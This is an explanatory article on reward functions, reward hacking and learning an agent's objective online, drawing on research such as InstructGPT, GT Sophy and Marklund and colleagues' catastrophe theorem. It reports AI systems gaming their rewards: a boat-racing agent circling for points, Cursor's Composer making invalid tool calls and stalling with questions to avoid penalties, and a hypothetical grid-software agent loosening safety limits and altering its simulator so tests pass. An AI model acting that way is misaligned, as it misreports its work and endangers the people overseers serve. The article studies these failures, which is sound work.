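# Learning an agent's objective from the consequences of its actions

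## Reward functions and the practice of fixing them before training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score. The reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the score is the total of these numbers. Developers usually choose the reward function first and then train the agent to maximise the total. In the alternative, online objective learning, the reward function changes in response to the consequences of the agent's actions while the agent is acting to maximise it.

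### The reinforcement-learning loop

An agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a reward before acting again. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat observes the temperature and can only turn the heater on or off. Suppose the reward is 1 for each step that leaves the room within a degree of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials, the learning algorithm makes the choices that led to more reward more likely, until the thermostat heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm.

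The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training changes the policy but not the reward function. The thermostat gets a number for what happened and has to learn which actions produce high numbers, because no one shows it the correct ones.

Rewards often arrive some time after the actions that earned them. Say the room is at 66°F and the heater adds one degree per step. The first two steps of heating earn nothing and the next eight earn 1 each, so ten steps under a sensible policy are worth 8 in total. Ten steps with the heater off are worth 0. A value function is a forecast of this kind, of the total reward that will follow from a given situation $s$ under a given policy $\pi$:

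$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots \mid s,\pi\,\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the next step, $r_2$ is the reward for the step after that, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less (the thermostat sum used $\gamma=1$). Many algorithms learn a value function from experience and use it to improve the policy.

The value function is easily confused with the reward function, but it is only a forecast of reward, so it can be wrong, and experience corrects it. A chess program that comes to rate a sacrifice highly has improved its forecast of winning, while its objective is still to win. In the standard setup, no experience counts as evidence against the reward function, because the reward function defines success. Lambert also warns that "value" has a second meaning in writing about AI, a moral or ethical principle,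 which is not the sense used in "value function".

Most agents see only part of their environment. The thermostat's sensor measures temperature but can't detect an open window, so a cold room can give the same reading whether the window is open or shut. The history, which is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given moment, holds more information than the latest observation. For example, if the room is still at 62°F after an hour of heating, a window is probably open. So in general, a policy chooses actions based on the history or a summary of it, such as a probability for each situation the agent might be in.

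### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A reward function for a thermostat takes one line to write, but other tasks are much harder to put into numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Its reward function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple version would probably leave out something the owner cares about. A reward function that included everything the owner cares about would be the true reward. Nobody can write that down in full, so the agent's reward function is a proxy reward, which only approximates the true one.

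Reward hacking occurs when an agent does very well by the proxy reward and badly by the true reward. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The developers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where players score by hitting targets along the course. They assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, repeatedly knocking over three targets and timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

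The learning algorithm in CoastRunners worked correctly, but the reward function was wrong. DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to a goal. Designers add shaping rewards because an agent learns slowly if it is rewarded only for the final result. These rewards can change which policy is best, and in CoastRunners they made circling in the lagoon worth more than finishing the course.

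### The two-stage pipeline

People who cannot write the reward function may still recognise good behaviour when they see it. A common approach is therefore to learn the reward function from human judgements, using a different kind of learning called supervised learning.

Supervised learning fits a function to labelled examples. To build a program that recognises cats, developers collect photographs, have people label each one "cat" or "no cat", and adjust the program's parameters until its outputs closely match the labels. They then test it on photographs it has not seen. The method depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones, but an agent's actions can lead to cases that do not. The labelled examples also stay the same during training, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent's actions determine what it observes next.

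In the two-stage pipeline, developers first fit a reward function to human judgements, then hold it fixed while they train a policy to maximise it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the best-known example, the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. The method starts with a language model that already produces fluent text and has had some training on examples of good answers.

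The developers first collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In their work with simulated robots and Atari games, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to rate them.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge an outcome. In InstructGPT it takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. The labels are choices between pairs, so the fitting needs a formula that turns numbers into predicted choices. Christiano and colleagues used this one, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips:

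$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the reward model gives two clips equal total reward, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50 percent. That chance rises to 73 percent if the first clip's total is higher by 1, and to 88 percent if it is higher by 2. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. Only the difference between totals affects the prediction, so the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary.

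Once they have a reward model, the developers train the policy against it by reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Most of the attraction is that this step needs no further human labels, because an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could feasibly judge. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make.

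The reward model is a proxy too, and developers take precautions. According to Lambert, the most common is a penalty for moving away from the model that the training started from:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score that the reward model $r_\theta$ gives to responses $y$ to prompts $x$. The second term measures how far the policy's probabilities for responses have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this drift is penalized. The penalty limits how much training can exploit the reward model's errors, but it does not correct them.

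Finally, the developers freeze the policy and release it. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy. Each training episode ended as soon as the reward model had scored the response, so nothing a user later did with an answer could affect its score. After release, a conversation changes the text the model works from, and therefore its replies, but it doesn't change the policy's parameters or the reward function.

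Developers can also run the two stages together. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) observe in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that learning a reward function and maximising it are typically different processes at different stages, but Christiano and colleagues interleaved them. People kept comparing new clips while the agent trained, and the reward model kept changing. Christiano and colleagues also tested gathering all the comparisons at the start. For this test, a program supplied the answers from the game's real score so that the researchers could check the results exactly. Agents trained this way did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the early clips taught the reward model only part of what mattered, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

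Current practice lies between the two. Lambert writes that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, and that the recipes vary widely between laboratories. Some rounds replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The InstructGPT sequence is still the clearest example of an objective that developers learn once and then keep fixed.

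### Revising the reward between runs

Reward functions usually change during a project. Armstrong and colleagues describe how a designer typically starts with a simple proxy, sees the agent find behaviour that scores well but doesn't achieve the intended goal, adds requirements to the reward function, and tries again.

Sony AI documented this routine in unusual detail for GT Sophy, an agent that races cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent's reward function as a "hand-tuned linear combination", meaning a weighted sum, of eight parts. The main part rewarded progress along the track. With that reward alone, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect its progress reward without risking a crash, so the designers added a bonus for gaining ground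 on opponents and a matching penalty for losing it.

Collisions were harder to handle because human stewards judge racing incidents by context, whereas the agent received only a signal that two cars had touched. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the team's attempts to penalise them. A penalty for any collision made the agent so timid that it braked near other cars and gave way to them. When the team made the penalty very large as a demonstration, the agent pulled over, let everyone pass, and then drove alone. The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent had caused. They had too few labelled incidents to train a classifier for blame, so they wrote rules by hand. Under every version, the agent learned to hit opponents in ways the rules did not cover. In a test against skilled players at the game's developer, just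 over a week before a public race in July 2021, it shoved cars aside and blocked so aggressively that the team was told stewards would have disqualified it.

In the week that remained, the team settled on a small penalty for any contact. Rear-end collisions brought a larger penalty that grew with the square of the speed difference, and on one track the team added a third for contact that was probably the agent's fault. GT Sophy lost the July event to four top human drivers by 86 points to 70, with two collision infractions to the humans' one. It won the October rematch 104 to 52.

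The win does not show that the reward function was right, because Wurman and colleagues made only small changes to the rewards between the two races, while also enlarging the network, improving the training and choosing better practice opponents. According to Sony AI, the penalty for any contact made the early agent timid, but stopped doing so once the agent drove better and trained against a better mix of cars. The same term in a reward function can produce different behaviour in different agents, which is one reason designers have to watch the agent as well as inspect the formula.

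"Fixed in advance" therefore usually means fixed for one training run. Between runs, a person looks at what the agent did, decides what was wrong, and edits the reward function.

Practitioners usually design reward functions by trial and error. In a survey of 24 experts reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92 percent had designed their latest reward function this way. Exceptions occur in games whose rules already define success. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) cites the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. For the far messier video game Dota 2, OpenAI's designers weighted many signals from the game according to expert opinion and results, and adjusted the weights a handful of times.

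People are not especially good at editing reward functions, even for small problems. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to write a reward function for an agent on a small grid. The agent has to stay fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of the experts, 53 percent wrote a function whose best policy departed from the task. They tended to score each situation by how good it seemed, while the algorithm adds the scores up over time. If "hungry but not thirsty" is scored at least as high as both fed states, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. The task was artificial, but it was also simple, and a real task offers more ways to go wrong.

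By March 2026 Cursor was retraining its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. The training process had discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers then began counting those examples as failures. Later Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The developers saw during monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and they changed the reward function. User reactions fed into every training cycle automatically, but the rule for converting them into reward changed only when an engineer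 noticed a fault and rewrote it.

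## What it means to learn an objective while acting, and the case for it

Cursor's engineers changed Composer's reward function by hand. In online objective learning, a rule chosen beforehand changes the reward function while the agent acts. Armstrong and colleagues call this rule a reward-learning process. For any history $h$, it assigns a probability $P(R\mid h)$ to each candidate reward function $R$. An agent might start with even odds on two candidates, see the results of its actions, and end up nearly certain of one.

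People say that an agent "learns its goal" in at least four situations, and one of the four does not fit this definition. A fitness assistant can illustrate them all. The example comes from Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), who suggest that the reward for a user who wants to get fitter could combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose the assistant proposes a plan each week, reads the user's watch, and asks every Sunday how satisfied the user is. It starts with this reward function:

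$$R = \text{steps} + \text{sleep} - 0.1\times\text{heart rate}$$

Steps are measured in thousands per day, sleep in hours per night, and resting heart rate in beats per minute. A week of running at dawn gives 12,000 steps, 6 hours of sleep and a heart rate of 60, so it scores 12 + 6 − 6 = 12. A week of lunchtime walks gives 9,000 steps, 8 hours of sleep and a heart rate of 62, and scores 10.8, so the assistant recommends the dawn runs.

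### Better means to the same goal

Now suppose the assistant discovers that this user can run at lunchtime instead, with the same steps and heart rate but 7.5 hours of sleep. The weekly score rises to 13.5. Like the thermostat, the assistant has found a better means to the same goal. This is not online objective learning, because its reward function would still score any given week as it did before.

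The difference matters because a system trying to learn a goal can learn a means by mistake. Most people who count their steps want to be fit, and care little about the count itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this confusion can do in an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can go on to the goal, where the reward is large, and then it returns to the ordinary state.

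Suppose the chance of moving on is 1 in 100 and the goal is worth 20. An agent that always tries to move on earns an average of about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because people approve of being on the way to the goal. Under the learned function, staying there forever earns 1 per step, while going on to the goal earns an average of only 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average possible.

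Ordinary methods of reward learning can produce this error. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it, but people also judge it by where it seems to be heading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single moves in this way, the formula recovers the value function instead of the reward function, given unlimited data. They also point to an agent with a learned reward function in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. A fitness assistant with the same fault would keep asking for steps after its user had hurt a knee.

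### Three ways to change the goal

Suppose the choice is again between the two original plans, and the user is unhappy after the dawn runs. The assistant triples the weight on sleep. Dawn runs now score 24 and lunchtime walks 26.8, so it recommends the walks. This time the objective has changed, and there are three accounts of what the change is for.

On one account, the assistant is estimating a true reward that is fixed but unknown. The user has always cared a great deal about sleep but could not have put a number on it. Suppose the assistant has two candidates, a "steps" function and a "sleep" function, with even odds. After a week of many steps and little sleep, the user has a 20 percent chance of being unhappy if the steps function is right and an 80 percent chance if the sleep function is right. The user reports being unhappy, and by Bayes' rule the probability of the sleep function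 rises from 50 to 80 percent. The list of candidates and the assumed link between the user's wishes and reports stay fixed.

That link can easily be wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's reward functions from their behaviour, usually assumes that they already act nearly optimally. A beginner who runs too hard for the first month may want to be fit but not know how to train, and a method that assumes competence would infer that the beginner wants to be exhausted. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this harder case, in which the person is still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some methods and settings, and show that in others no guarantee is possible.

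On another account, the true reward itself changes and the assistant has to track it. Suppose ten weeks of reports favour the steps function, then the user has a baby and two weeks of reports favour sleep. Each report multiplies the odds by four, as in the example above. An assistant that assumes a fixed true reward will still put the odds at 65,536 to 1 in favour of steps. One that counts only the last four weeks will be at even odds, and two more weeks of reports favouring sleep will bring it to 256 to 1 in favour of sleep. This second assistant assumes a fixed window instead of a fixed reward. It will lag behind the user if the window is too long, and may mistake a few bad nights for a change in the reward if it is too short.

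Most of the research assumes a fixed true reward. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), inverse reinforcement learning, preference learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback all assume a single objective "whose authority does not change over time". An agent that tracks a changing reward also has to consider whether it caused the change.

In the remaining account, which Silver and Sutton propose, the assistant adjusts its reward function to serve a fixed higher standard, the user's satisfaction. The weights do not have to match anything the user wants. If rewarding steps alone produced the most satisfied users, it would be correct even for someone who has no interest in steps. Satisfaction is the goal here, whereas for an estimator it is only evidence. If a polite user reports nine out of ten every week, an estimator that allows for politeness learns nothing from the reports,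 but an assistant that is adjusting its reward function to raise satisfaction has succeeded.

So something always stays fixed. In the notation of Armstrong and colleagues, the agent's expected score for a complete history is

$$\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

This is a single function from histories to numbers, and it does not change during the run. Mathematically, online objective learning is therefore a fixed goal with a longer formula. In practice, it changes what the designers have to write down before the agent starts. They need a rule for responding to the user's reports, but not the right weights for every user and circumstance. This matters more when the right reward function would be harder to supply in advance.

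### How much a fixed goal has to contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest recent argument that it would be very hard to give a capable agent a safe fixed goal. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want.

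The argument concerns reward functions that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. An outcome here is everything the agent will observe over the whole run. For a coding agent, this would include all future requests, data and test logs. The true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, but the agent receives only a proxy for that reward.

Marklund and colleagues measure, in bits, how much information the proxy carries about the true reward. If designers convey their wishes in a message of fixed length, the message must have at least that many bits. One answer to "which of these two is better?" supplies at most one bit.

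The order of events is also part of the argument. The designers settle the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Formally, once the true reward is given, the proxy is independent of the environment:

$$\hat r \perp \rho^* \mid r^*$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $\rho^*$ is the environment and $r^*$ is the true reward. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

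Skilfully pursuing a random goal should earn a much lower true reward, on average, than behaving randomly. A humanoid robot running on an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. But a superintelligent robot that skilfully maximised a randomly chosen reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result would probably be terrible for people. Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold between the two average rewards and call any average below it catastrophic.

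Two more assumptions make the mathematics tractable. The true reward of one outcome tells nothing about the true reward of any other, and the true reward is independent of what the agent is able to bring about. Given all this, an agent can stay at or above the threshold only if

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big)$$

The left side is the information that the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $V$ is the safety threshold, and $v$ is the mean plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that results from optimising the best uninformed reward function. An uninformed reward function contains no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. The term $p$ is the greatest attainability of any outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment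 could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here both are for yes-or-no events, with probabilities $V$ and $v$:

$$V\log_2\frac{V}{v}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}$$

For example, $V=0.5$ and $v=0.01$ would follow from a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The two terms are then 2.82 and −0.49, so the divergence is about 2.33 bits, roughly the information needed to turn a 1 percent chance of a good outcome into a 50 percent chance.

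The factor $1/p$ is there because the designers do not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. The proxy therefore has to work like a contingency plan: aim for this outcome, or if that is impossible, for the next one on the list. If the probability $p$ that each outcome is attainable is one in a million, the agent will go through about a million entries before it finds one it can reach, and the proxy has to contain about 2.3 million bits.

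That is only about 290 kilobytes of data, but people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons to supply it, whereas the backflipping robot took 900. If the designers supplied only 100,000 comparisons, the same inequality would cap the average true reward at about 0.07, far below the threshold of 0.5.

The requirement depends mostly on $p$. If $p$ is a thousand times smaller, the requirement is a thousand times larger, but if $v$ is a hundred times smaller, the divergence only rises from 2.3 to 5.6 bits. Nobody has measured $p$ for a real agent. For their coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The number of outcomes is plausible, but the terabytes are more doubtful. The divergence measures the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe one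 in full, so it depends on how rare safe outcomes are. For the divergence to reach a terabyte with $V=0.5$, $v$ would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. It could be that small if nearly every possible stream of data is noise, but they do not show that it is.

Their example of a catastrophe is easier to assess than the numbers. A coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Engineers could patch this fault once they saw it, but they could not list every such fault in advance.

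*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. Its Proxy Compression Hypothesis is that optimising a proxy that compresses a richer objective inevitably leads to reward hacking.

### Leaving the goal open

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts between people. What economists call a complete contract would specify the payment for every action in every state of the world, and nobody writes one. Even a simple contract to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People drafting a contract cannot think of everything, thinking through the possibilities costs money, and a court may be unable to verify some of the facts that matter. Designers of reward functions face much the same difficulties.

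Some contracts are incomplete on purpose, because parties who expect to know more later may do better to sign something short now and renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to planned changes to a reward function in AI. The comparison is weaker for what fills the gaps in the meantime. Suppose a contract pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and does not mention the vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase, because law and custom add an implied term about breaking things. A robot with a reward for moving boxes has no implied terms, so it knocks the vase over. Leaving a goal open is therefore riskier for an agent than for an employee, unless the agent has some way to find out what people would expect of it.

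Online objective learning drops the assumption that the proxy, given the true reward, is independent of the environment. The fitness assistant's weights in week twelve depend on what happened in the first eleven weeks, and therefore on the environment. Learning the objective this way could greatly reduce the number of bits needed to specify it. In a simple version of the model by Marklund and colleagues, the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. Designers who fix the goal in advance have to provide for every group, which takes about 2.3 bits per group on average. If they could wait to see which group was attainable, they would have to provide for only that one.

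Marklund and colleagues list three ways updating reduces the burden on designers. The designers can give feedback as they watch the agent act, as the user does every Sunday. The agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, such as whether an extra hour of sleep is worth a missed run. It can also learn about people's wishes directly from the environment, such as from a calendar that shows a cancelled gym membership. Learning from the environment conflicts with another assumption of the theorem, that the true reward is independent of what the agent can bring about. A user's reactions depend on what the user wants, so if the user is part of the environment, the true reward affects which outcomes are possible.

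None of this proves that online learning is safe. The theorem does not establish how much information an agent needs when its assumptions fail, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continual updating can avert catastrophe. The advantage of online learning in the simple model also depends on the designers finding out what is attainable before the agent acts on it, but a very capable agent may well find out first.

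Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, had already given a partial answer in a different model, where a person cares about several features of the world, the agent's reward function includes only some of them, and resources are limited. Their example is a content recommendation system. The person cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. The resource limit is that the squares of the four amounts can sum to at most 100.

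Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two features at 7, for a total of 16. The reward function includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. At first the agent helps by raising these two at the expense of the others. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the agent can still raise its own score, so it continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the others are at 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under broad conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete reward function eventually makes the person worse off without limit, if the neglected features can fall far enough.

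Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person replace the reward function at regular intervals. Each time, the person names the features that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. In the example, the person names revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, then switches the agent off. They prove that every interval brings an improvement if the agent wastes no resources, the agent changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates, and the person remains able to change the reward function. If the agent can be wasteful, it might ruin an unnamed feature for a tiny gain in a named one, so the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once.

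This is good evidence that updating can help in principle. But a powerful agent might well act faster than people can respond, and the model assumes the person always knows which features matter most at the time.

### If the other assumptions fail

The first version of the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, which is plainly false of people. A user who hates one sleepless week will probably hate the next one too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, which groups outcomes into clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same true reward, and the rewards of different clusters are independent. The formula stays the same, except that $p$ is now the greatest attainability of any cluster.

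They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together, which would make a cluster no easier to reach than a single outcome. But suppose a cluster contains a thousand outcomes, each with an independent one in a million chance of being attainable. The agent then has about a one in a thousand chance of being able to reach at least one of them, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. With a million outcomes per cluster, it falls to less than 4 bits. The truth probably lies between these cases, but the theorem doesn't determine where. The theorem also leaves out rules that cut across clusters. "Never let me sleep less than six hours" rules out a vast number of outcomes in one sentence, although a strong optimiser may still find outcomes that obey the rule but are bad for some other reason.

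The theorem is also limited to objectives that reward outcomes. It does not cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as allowing the assistant to suggest only plans that a qualified trainer would approve. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, which seems too broad. InstructGPT's reward model scored each response before anyone had used it, which is closer to judging an action than an outcome. If designers judge actions, the assistant can do no better than the trainer's judgement allows. Rewarding outcomes is appealing, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, because designers could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

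The agent in the theorem is also close to a perfect optimiser, since it knows its environment and finds the best possible policy. Marklund and colleagues show that a weaker agent can do well with a poor proxy. They add a penalty for moving away from harmless, uninformed behaviour, much like the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. They prove that, however little information the proxy is allowed to carry, some choice of proxy and penalty strength makes the agent do better on average than harmless behaviour alone. The proof requires only that some harmless policies are better than others. They call the result Goldilocks' Law, because the agent must be neither too weak nor too strong.

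The fitness assistant shows why this is plausible. If it can only make small changes to ordinary exercise plans, rewarding steps will probably do most users some good. If it can do anything, it might find a way to make the watch record steps that nobody took. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar finding by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. Paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them by their pupils' test scores, because strong rewards for what is easy to measure draw effort away from what is harder to measure.

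Goldilocks' Law does not provide a way to find the right penalty strength or predict the size of the benefit. Limiting the agent also limits the good it can do, so Marklund and colleagues suggest online learning as a possible way to reduce the risk without giving up capability. Their theorem also does not settle what happens when developers freeze a system before release. Such a system no longer explicitly maximises anything, though it might behave as if it did, and Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when it is safe to future work.

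## What the consequences of an action can show about a goal

Revising an objective during a run only helps if the agent can learn something from its observations about what the objective should be. The fitness assistant's observations might record 12,000 steps a day and six hours of sleep a night, but the assistant cannot determine from those figures alone whether the week was good. For the assistant to learn about the goal from them, someone has to give it a rule that links observations to candidate reward functions.

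### Dewey's value learner

Dewey, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), described an agent of this sort and called it a value learner. It starts without knowing its utility function, which scores a complete future and so does the job of a reward function here. At each step it chooses the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{f}P(f\mid h,a)\sum_U P(U\mid f)\,U(f)$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $f$ is a complete history that could follow from it. The inner sum, over candidate utility functions $U$, is the expected score of a complete history, as defined earlier. The agent weights it by the probability of that future, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent uses the probabilities that would hold in the imagined future, which gives an agent that can choose its evidence a reason to choose carefully.

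Take the fitness assistant again, with even odds on the steps function and the sleep function. The user has just reported being unhappy after a week of dawn runs. The assistant has one more week to plan, and no further report will come. As before, dawn runs and lunchtime walks score 12 and 10.8 under the steps function, and 24 and 26.8 under the sleep function. The totals depend on what the complaint is supposed to mean:

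| Assumed meaning of the complaint | Probability of the sleep function | Dawn runs | Lunchtime walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user needs more sleep | 80% | 21.6 | 23.6 |
| Nothing, since beginners always complain | 50% | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| The training is hard enough to work | 20% | 14.4 | 14.0 |

The assistant applies the formula correctly in all three rows, recommending walks in the first two and dawn runs in the third. The designers could let it weigh the three assumptions against each other and revise those weights, but they would then have to specify what counts as evidence for an assumption, and that specification would stay fixed. Dewey writes that a value learner can learn any utility function if its designers provide "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function".

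A rule about goals can predict everything the user will ever do or report and still be wrong about what the user wants. Scientific instruments also depend on assumptions, but a faulty thermometer usually leads to bad predictions that reveal the fault.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the 2020 paper by Armstrong and colleagues, gives an example in which an AI tries to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, and asks one of them at random. The guard answers "cake". This rules out two of the four possibilities, so either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard is a liar and people prefer death. The AI has learned how the guard's honesty and people's preference are related, but without an assumption about the guard it knows no more about the preference than before.

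The post compares this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be the case. The comparison is a little loose, because Alice's liking for cake seems to be an ordinary fact about her, whatever the status of moral truths. Even so, somebody has to decide whether her preference is what she chooses, what she says, or what she would say after long reflection.

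### The same behaviour and the opposite goal

People's behaviour has the same ambiguity as the guard's answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that an observer already knows a person's policy $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this policy into the person's reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. Any pair with $p(R)=\pi$ fits the evidence perfectly.

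Say the fitness user can either run or stay in bed each morning, and always runs. At least three pairs fit:

| Reward for running | Reward for staying in bed | Planner | How to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the higher reward | Make running easier |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the option with the lower reward | Keep the user in bed |
| 0 | 0 | Runs whatever the rewards are | Nothing would help |

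The planner in the last row ignores the reward function, so it is compatible with any reward function. The change in the second row also works for any reward function. If the sign of every reward is reversed and the planner seeks the worst outcome instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any goal without some assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without such an assumption, whatever an agent does to help, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

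Some other ambiguities are easier to deal with. Doubling every reward doesn't change which outcomes are better. Another ambiguity may go away if the observer sees the user in enough different circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a trivial reward function that equals the logarithm of the probability of each action. If the user runs on 80 percent of mornings and stays in bed on the rest, running gets −0.22 and staying in bed gets −1.61, and the usual formula for noisy choice turns these numbers back into 80 and 20 percent. Such a function only describes a habit, and an experiment that changes the user's circumstances can help to show this, because the habit may change while the true reward stays the same.

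This test cannot rule out the reversed pair, because it predicts the same behaviour as the original in every circumstance. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers a less extreme case, in which people give more weight to good experiences than to bad ones. It finds that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in another where the rewards are on a different scale. An observer cannot tell them apart just by watching, but may be able to by changing the environment.

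A change in behavior can be hard to interpret even when its cause is known. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button. The switch may have overridden the machine's wish to press the first button, freed it to press the second, or changed which one it likes. The machine's complete program is compatible with all three explanations. An assistant faces the same problem if a user stops running after starting a new medicine.

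Scientists often prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair, meaning a goal and a method of choosing actions, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for the user's behaviour, a few more instructions produce the pair with no goal. A believable pair has to produce the same behaviour and also describe the user's biases in great detail. For instance, people will pay more for goods after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and a full account would have to explain quantitatively why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

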